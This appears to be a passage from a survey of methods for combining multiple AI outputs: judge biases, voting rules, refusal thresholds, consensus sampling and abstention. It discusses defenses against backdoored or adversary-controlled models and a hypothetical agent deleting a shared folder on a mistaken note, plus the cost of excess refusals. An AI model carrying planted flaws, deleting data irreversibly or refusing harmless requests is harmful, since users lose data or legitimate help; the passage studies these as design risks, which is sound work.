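A judge that scores drafts of the letter can override the model's disposition. Suppose one draft in ten recommends taking the job, and the judge always scores those drafts highest. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one recommends the job, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. With 25 drafts, it is 93 percent. A majority vote over the same drafts would almost always recommend staying.

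Judges do have leanings of this kind. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which are trained to score text the way human raters would. The models scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher and words about love and friendship lower. The difference appeared even when the training data were identical. A Llama-based judge might therefore favor the letters that recommend the job, though scores for single words are only indirect evidence about letters.

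Judges also favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. It matters most when the drafts come from several models, because drafts from a single model all have the same author.

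Using several models as judges dilutes each one's bias, but their agreement is a poor guide to what people would think. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that readers and models picked from the same documents. In a typical document, each reader or model picked 14 of the 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 picks in common, while two models had 8.7.

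### Combining a judge's scores

A judge's scores can also change when someone rewords its instructions, so a designer might combine scores from several wordings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each set of scoring instructions and compared ways of combining the five scores. The table shows how well each result correlated with human scores on three collections of text, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

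| How the five scores are combined | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score with over half the votes, other cases dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Score with over half the votes, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favor the third rule, but its lead is misleading. A score with over half the votes is always the most common score, so the first and third rules give the same result whenever the third gives one. The whole gain from 0.47 to 0.63 comes from leaving out the cases where no score got over half the votes. The fourth rule keeps every case, but it beat plain averaging on only one of the three collections. Many of these differences are also within the margin of error.

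This can exclude many cases. When the judge could choose from more than two scores, no score won a majority in 41 percent of cases. A researcher comparing chatbots can discard those cases, but a user who asked for advice still needs a reply.

### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents ten times each on 200 factual questions that required them to find and combine several documents. Mehta compared a majority vote over three runs with a stricter rule of answering only if all three agree. The last two columns follow from Mehta's figures.

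| Model | Right, one run | Right, vote of three | Questions answered when all three must agree | Right among those | Wrong answers per 100 questions, one run | Wrong answers per 100 questions, all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 26.4 | 6.9 |
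| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 27.8 | 17.2 |

Voting raised accuracy by at most two points. Requiring the runs to agree raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only about one point for Gemini. This rule withholds answers when the runs disagree rather than correcting them, and many of the withheld answers are right. On the questions where Claude's runs disagreed, a single run would have been right about 71 percent of the time.

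According to Mehta, voting had a weak effect because an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, and repeated runs often take the same one. These agents only read documents, so running them again did no harm. An agent that sends money or deletes files can't do the task three times and keep the best result. It would have to try the task in a copy of the system first, or vote on each action before taking it.

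Voting on each action may not correct an earlier mistake that every sample shares. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent first notes, wrongly, that nobody uses a certain folder. When it later votes on whether to delete the folder, every sample has that note in its context, so the vote will probably be unanimous for deletion. A designer could instead start several fresh runs before any irreversible action and have each one check the folder without seeing the note.

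### Thresholds other than a majority

If a system can tell refusals from helpful answers, it doesn't have to follow the majority. It could refuse whenever at least two of five answers are refusals. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common harmful requests are.

Suppose that helping with a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Suppose also that the model refuses harmful requests 80 percent of the time and harmless ones 20 percent of the time, and that the votes are independent. The last three columns show the weighted total of errors per 1,000 requests, counting each wrongful refusal as 1 and each harmful request the model helps with as 10.

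| Refusals needed | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | Equal costs, half of requests harmful | Ten to one, half harmful | Ten to one, a tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 336 | 338 | 605 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | **135** | **165** | 243 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | **58** | 319 | **110** |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% | 135 | 1,317 | 269 |

If refusing a harmless request is as bad as helping with a harmful one, the best threshold is a majority of three refusals. If helping with a harmful request is ten times as bad, the best threshold falls to two. But if only a tenth of the requests are harmful, a majority is best again, because harmless requests then outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

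The general rule is to refuse after seeing *r* refusals if

κ · P(*r* refusals | harmful) / P(*r* refusals | harmless) > 1,

where κ is the odds that a request is harmful multiplied by the cost ratio. In the ten-to-one example with half the requests harmful, κ is 10. Two refusals out of five are a quarter as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one, and 10 × ¼ is above 1, so the system should refuse. For one refusal the ratio is 1/64, so it should help.

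This changes if the votes tend to be wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models each vote as depending partly on a factor common to all of them, and ρ measures how strongly. The paper estimates ρ at about 0.6 on average for models from different families. With that value in the example, the ratio for one refusal rises from 1/64 to about 0.28. Ten times that is above 1, so the system should now refuse if even one of the five answers is a refusal. Four helpful answers are weaker evidence that a request is harmless if the cause of an error in one probably affected the others too. The lowest achievable cost also rises, from 165 to about 405.

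For repeated samples from a single model, the median estimate of ρ was 1.00, so five votes are worth no more than one. In the example, the system would then do better to refuse every request (a loss of 500) than to follow the model (a loss of 1,100).

Li and Hai tested their approach on 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models judged whether claims had support, whether math solutions and programs were correct, and whether answers were true. Li and Hai chose thresholds using half of the items and measured the cost on the other half. Majority voting had an average cost of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing thresholds by cost, as if the votes were independent, reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Allowing for correlation changed the threshold in 41 percent of cases, but most of the reduction came from considering costs at all. These were questions of fact, and κ never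 exceeded 4.

A lower threshold deliberately changes how the system behaves. If two refusals in five are enough, a request that the model refuses 30 percent of the time is refused 47 percent of the time, and one that it refuses half the time is refused 81 percent of the time. A majority vote over five answers would instead lower the 30 percent to 16. The lower threshold can therefore partly correct a model that is too willing to help, but it builds in the designer's view of which mistakes are worse, and it refuses harmless requests more often than a majority vote would.

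### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that works on whole replies and doesn't need a judge. It uses *k* different models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, but doesn't require identifying which ones.

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a reply.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models would have written exactly that reply.
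3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and return the reply with that probability.
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after *R* failed rounds.

For example, suppose three models would write a certain reply with probabilities 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, and *s* is 2. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.025 and the average of all three is 0.15, so when the algorithm samples this reply, it returns it one time in six. If only one of the models could write the reply, the two lowest probabilities are 0 and the algorithm never returns it.

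The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In any round, the chance of returning a particular reply is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models give it, which can't exceed the average probability the safest models give it. Repeating this for up to *R* rounds multiplies the risk by at most *R*. Suppose there are three models, *s* is 2 and *R* is 20. If the two safest models each write something harmful once in a million replies, the system does so at most 20 times in a million, even if an attacker controls the third.

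The algorithm's abstention rate depends on how much the safe models' distributions overlap, measured as in the bound for rewordings. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds, which is about 12 percent for 20 rounds and 0.5 percent for 50. Long replies are a problem because two good models may rarely write the same one. Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the reply, but leave most of this to future work.

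Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on models that had learned a useful habit together with different unwanted ones. When each model began nearly every reply with its own unwanted word, the algorithm abstained on all 64 requests. In a test on medical advice, it avoided harm mainly by giving almost no advice. Their own method compares the models one token at a time and answered far more often. But when they accepted anything that three of four models supported, it gave 1 bad medical reply out of 80 with one model trained on bad advice, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

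Consensus sampling suits rare harms, such as a hidden flaw that one developer planted in its model's code, but it does little for unstable values. If even the safe models help with a harmful request 10 percent of the time, then with 20 rounds the upper limit on the chance of a harmful response is 200 percent, which guarantees nothing. The algorithm also requires each model's exact probabilities, which a company using rented models may not be able to get.

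### Declining, asking or handing over

When the answers disagree, a system can decline to answer, ask the user a question or pass the case to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of declining to Chow in 1970. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives the basic rule that if a wrong answer is *K* times as bad as no answer, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − 1/*K*. For *K* = 10, that is 90 percent.

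If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target error rate among answered questions is α, even a perfect filter must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions, a limit that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. To match the error rate that Claude reached in Mehta's test when all three runs agreed, a perfect filter would have declined about 7 percent of the questions, while the agreement rule declined 38 percent. Training a model to decline can also lose correct answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, a model declined 878 hard math problems, 75 percent of which a version without the penalty would have solved.

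When the question is whether to help a user, declining to answer also amounts to refusing. A system that declines whenever its votes are close has therefore lowered its threshold for refusing.

Asking the user works best when the model's answers differ because a fact is missing. For example, the model might help the user who wanted to read the email of a mother with dementia when a paraphrase mentions the mother's earlier consent, and refuse when it doesn't. The system can then ask whether she agreed. However, the user may lie, and someone who tries several replies can learn which one works. Asking also won't resolve the disagreement if the model's answers differ over how much privacy matters compared with protection from fraud.

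A person can decide such a case and take responsibility for it, but this takes time and brings in the reviewer's own values. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to limit the number of cases passed on. It stops sampling early when one answer is clearly ahead, and refuses when its sampling budget seems too small to identify the most common answer. A refused case can then go to a person or another model, or be retried with a larger budget. On one set of math problems, the system refused about half and got 82.5 percent of the rest right.

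When an agent is about to do something irreversible, waiting for a person's approval will often be worth the delay. But Mehta warns that runs may disagree more often on rare kinds of question or in minority languages, so some users could wait longer or get fewer answers than others.

Unanimous answers can still be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was right only 77 percent of the time. If a system sends reviewers only the disagreements, they will never see the unanimous errors, which made up about 40 percent of Claude's wrong answers in Mehta's test. Reviewers could find some of these errors by also checking a random sample of the unanimous answers, about six in every 50 of which would be wrong.
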